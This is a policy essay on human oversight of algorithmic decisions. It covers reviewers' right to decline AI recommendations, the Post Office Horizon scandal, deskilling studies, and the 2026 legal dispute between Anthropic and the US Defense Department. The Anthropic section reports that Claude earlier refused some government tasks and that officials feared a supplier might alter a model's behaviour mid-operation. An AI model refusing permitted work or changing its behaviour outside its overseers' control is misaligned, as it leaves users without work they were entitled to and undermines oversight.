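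A programmer can work without AI more easily than someone whose whole job is to review its output. If a council hires someone to check risk scores and she refuses to look at them, it could reasonably move her to other work. An exemption can also harm other people. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of every 100 cancers with software and 85 without it. Her patients should not have more cancers missed because of her beliefs, so the hospital would need to have a colleague read those scans with the software, or give her work where the software doesn't affect the results.

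There is little evidence on how common such objections are. National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026) says only that some employers are receiving requests, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) describes the issue as new. The abstract of *Assessing Employee Legal Protections* (2025) notes that scholars have written very little about it. The pope's encyclical on AI may lead to more requests, though the law firm Stinson points out that it does not forbid Catholics to use AI.

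Many objections to AI are secular. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not using generative AI. Environmental harm came up 25 times, and the practices of AI companies, such as how they train their models, came up 24 times. Another 20 reasons concerned general mistrust of AI, worse code or the loss of programming skills. These counts do not show what share of scientists refuse AI. A scientist who expects bad code might change her mind after testing it, but even excellent code may not persuade one who thinks the company trained its model unethically.

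A purely environmental objection may not count as religious under Title VII. British law could be broader, because an appeal tribunal accepted in 2009 that belief in man-made climate change can qualify for protection from discrimination.

Doctors sometimes describe a dispute about accuracy or responsibility as a matter of conscience. At a Zagreb panel on conscientious objection and AI, speakers said that AI must not replace doctors' judgement, according to HINA's *Doctors and legal experts* (2026). A doctor can agree with that and still use AI every day, provided she can override it.

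### What reviewers can borrow

Declaring an objection in advance suits someone who objects to a whole task. Doogan and Wood told their employer at the start, which gave it time to arrange cover, and a caseworker who will not use risk scores could do the same before she gets any files. A reviewer can't say in advance which recommendations will be wrong, but she can say early that she doubts the software on a certain kind of case, so that her manager can have someone examine it.

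An objecting midwife has done enough once a willing colleague takes over the patient. When a reviewer hands over a file because they suspect an error, the colleague also needs to know about the suspected error before the decision is final, as in the version of remonstration suggested for the home-care case. Otherwise, a colleague who always accepts recommendations will leave the error in place.

Italy's rule that hospitals must provide abortions regardless of who objects would suit other organisations too. An applicant for benefits should not have to wait longer because her caseworker won't use the software, so the office needs a fallback. The office should not penalise the objector, but it can fairly give her other work in exchange. Otherwise her colleagues have to do more work because of her exemption, as the one willing gynaecologist in Molise may be doing.

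Reviewers should have to give factual reasons for declining a recommendation, even though conscientious objectors do not. In Scotland, the Abortion Act lets an objector prove her objection with a statement on oath. That makes sense for a claim about her own conscience, but a reviewer could sincerely swear that a risk score is wrong and be mistaken. She could also use an override to act on a personal conviction. For example, a caseworker who disapproves of unmarried parents might decline recommendations to help them and say only that the software had misjudged the family. Asking her to identify a wrong record or a missing fact, as suggested earlier, would make her motive harder to hide.

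## What the organisation must provide

A reviewer can decline a recommendation and name the record it left out, but other people usually have to answer her, decide the case and find out whether the software will make the same mistake again.

### Toyota's andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord. A signal board called an andon shows which workstation needs help, and a team leader comes over while the car keeps moving. That section of the line stops when the car reaches the end of the station, unless the team leader has solved the problem and cancelled the signal. It also stops if nobody comes. Jeffrey Liker, who describes the system in *The Toyota Way* (2004), says the team leader has about 15 to 30 seconds. Plants keep seven to ten cars between sections, so when one section stops, the next can keep working for several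 minutes.

Most requests therefore cause little disruption. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reports that a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and only about one of those pulls stopped the line.

The default also favours the worker, because the line stops if a manager ignores her. In the office described earlier, by contrast, unread recommendations took effect at midnight. Because each pull shows where and when it happened, supervisors can see which station keeps having trouble and look for the cause.

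A cord that lets workers stop the production line works only if managers respond well when someone pulls it. Former workers at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that the rule had been never to stop the line. Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant as a joint venture in 1984 with many of the same workers, who now had a cord and were expected to use it. Quality improved greatly, but training and job security also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cord alone.

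An office could copy this with a "hold" button that sends a case to an experienced colleague, who must answer within two hours. The office would need enough of these colleagues. If 20 reviewers each hold three cases a day and each case takes ten minutes to discuss, the discussions would take up ten hours of the colleagues' time a day, more than one full-time job. A wrong risk score is also harder to spot than a loose bolt, so the button would help mainly with errors that reviewers already suspect.

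### Disputing a Horizon shortfall

Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices, had no such button. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the screen showed a shortfall.

From 2005, a sub-postmaster had to declare her accounts at the end of each trading period, usually four or five weeks, before she could start the next. If they showed a shortfall, she could pay it by cash or cheque. If it was at least £150, she could also "settle centrally", which moved it to an account with the Post Office. The screen had no option to dispute the figure. The Post Office had earlier let branches hold a disputed sum in a suspense account, but it withdrew this option.

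The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error". The Post Office took this to mean that sub-postmasters were liable for any shortfall they couldn't explain. In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 3)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser ruled that this interpretation was wrong. But a sub-postmaster who wanted to prove a computer error needed detailed transaction records, which Fujitsu held.

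Sub-postmasters with shortfalls could ring a Post Office helpline. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang it 91 times as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He had no lawyer, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, said one shortfall doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge.

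In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office Ltd* (2021). It said the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred, when the prosecution should have proved that one had. The court upheld three other convictions because Horizon data had not been essential to them. Some disputed shortfalls were real, so the Post Office could not have written them all off and needed a way to investigate them.

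Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. In July 2025 the public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, which puts the number of people convicted at about 1,000. The report says at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also finds that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors.

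The Post Office treated each complaint as a separate debt, though any of them could have helped it find a bug. In 2013 it finally began weekly meetings to collect reports of Horizon faults, and one of its lawyers then learned that someone had ordered that minutes be shredded. According to the Court of Appeal, he warned in writing that this could amount to perverting the course of justice.

### Who decides the case instead

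Even an organisation that welcomes refusals needs enough staff time to decide cases without the software. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week. A reviewer takes five minutes to decide a case with the software's recommendation and 40 minutes without it. Five reviewers working 35 hours each have 175 hours, and handling every case with the software takes 83 of them. Each refusal adds 35 minutes, so the remaining 92 hours allow about 157 refusals. Staffing therefore limits refusals to about 16 per cent of cases, even if policy allows more. If the office had to switch off the software, it could decide only 262 cases a week and the other 738 would wait.

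Staff also need to remember how to decide without help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

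| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less attentive without it.

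However, the study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. The rate with AI was also lower than the earlier unaided rate, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the fall might partly reflect reduced attention, which might recover faster than lost ability. The result is a good reason to check for deskilling elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

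In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, so that they would stay able to take over. An office could have reviewers decide one case in 20 without the software. In the invented office above, this would take about 29 hours a week, nearly a third of its spare time.

### Measures from the EDPS

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the decisions are automated, and provide the oversight that automated decisions need. For example, police in Durham, in northern England, introduced a tool in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. Under the EDPS's presumption, the force could not have counted those officers as sufficient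 oversight.

The system should alert a reviewer when a case needs human attention, for instance when a welfare applicant's income records conflict with what she declared, and hand over the case if necessary. It should show the confidence level of its result and how it reached it, on a screen that encourages the reviewer to think critically. Staff need training in what the system does well and badly. Telling them about its limits isn't enough, so the system should also stop or change what it is doing in conditions it can't handle.

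Handing over a case does little good if the person receiving it is unprepared. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The plane's automated controls sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots had too little information and training and struggled to override the system in an emergency.

### Testing whether refusal works

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations among real ones, as airports do with baggage screeners. X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, then show the screener whether she caught them.

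The planted errors have to be rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. An office that plants many errors will make its reviewers more alert than usual, so the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch.

Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 40 cases a day, and one case in 100 is planted as a test. Over 20 working days, they will see 160 planted cases in total. If they catch 96, the office can estimate its detection rate at 60 per cent, give or take 8 percentage points. Each reviewer will have seen only about eight planted cases, too few to judge individual performance.

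A planted error can also test what happens after a refusal. The office could ask a reviewer to openly decline the faulty recommendation, then record how long it takes someone to respond and whether a manager reinstates it. The office must remove every planted case before it affects a real person.

Planted test cases contain only errors that somebody thought of, so the office should also audit real decisions. Refusals are usually rare, so it has to sample them separately. If reviewers declined 300 of 10,000 recommendations, a random sample of 300 files would include only about nine refusals.

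| Invented figures | All cases | Files audited | Wrong recommendations in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,700 | 150 | 6 | 388 |
| Declined | 300 | 150 | 90 | 180 |

In this office, reviewers corrected about 180 errors and rejected about 120 sound recommendations, so their refusals helped on balance. But they missed 388 of the 568 wrong recommendations. An audit of refusals alone would have left out those 388 and made the office look much better than it was.

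The time spent on each case can show that nobody is checking. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected over two months, using a system that flagged claims for denial. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete and said the process sped up payment for routine treatments. No one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though some of the denials may have been correct.

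Finally, the office should check what happened to people who declined recommendations. It can compare their appraisals, shifts and promotions over the following year with those of colleagues who had similar caseloads. In a small office this comparison will prove little, so someone outside the management line should also interview staff, including those who left.

All this requires records of who declined what, and a manager could use the same records to punish those who declined. The Right to Override Act's ban on sharing individual override data would prevent some of that, but would also make retaliation harder to detect.

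Aviation has reduced a similar conflict by keeping the records away from the regulator. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing on what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. An organisation could similarly have a separate unit hold its override logs. The unit would give managers only totals, recurring faults and, as suggested earlier for nurses, findings of poor work.

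### When the organisation can't afford to refuse

An organisation that wants to act on its reviewers' objections may be unable to because it depends on somebody else. Years after the Horizon judgments, the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run the system because the replacement was late. The Polish state required job centres to use profiling, although many of them found it useless.

Dependence on a funder makes it harder for an organisation to refuse that funder's recommendations. Suppose two charities each hold reserves worth three months of spending. A council provides 15 per cent of one charity's income and 80 per cent of the other's, and asks both to use software that their staff think is unsafe. If they refuse and lose the council's money, the first can cover the gap for 20 months, but the second will run out in less than four. Their staff may have identical rights to object, but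 only the first charity has much time to find another funder.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

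In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also said existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

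On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested.

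At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two laws and told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But it had other customers and investors to rely on. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion in November by listing its shares. A small supplier that earned most of its income from the department might have given in before the deadline.

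### Two courts, two answers

The department's case rested on control and trust. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception. He also objected to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

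Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backs the department, adds that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. This concern is serious because a commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will do. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company decide how the armed forces use lawful technology.

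Anthropic could answer that it was setting terms for its own product and had offered to leave. The California court also found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once it was deployed. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that when Judge Rita Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude".

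Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the appeals court's reasoning differed from Lin's.

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
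| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract term |
| Could the company's chance to respond come afterwards? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The statutes explain much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026), but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. Lin had described the department's terms of use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court also relied on Claude's earlier refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

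The courts also disagreed about the government's reasons for acting. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the threat came only after the argument became public. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael was still emailing Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit thought the department's willingness to keep dealing with Anthropic through years of public advocacy suggested that speech was not the problem. If that is right, the First Amendment protects a company that explains its refusal in public, but does little to protect the refusal itself.

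Both courts accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The dispute is about what else it may do to a company that refuses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The majority thought a complete break was reasonable because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would be slow and uncertain.

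On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

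OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so the department still had access to AI. But it found it hard to do without Claude. Hegseth called Anthropic's position a betrayal and, in the same post, required the company to keep supplying its services for up to six months. Contractors face a similar problem if Claude is built into other software they use, and National Law Review suggests that some may remove it entirely because they can't tell how far the ban reaches. Before a dispute begins, a buyer could find out how dependent it is on a supplier by running some of its work on another supplier's system for a week.
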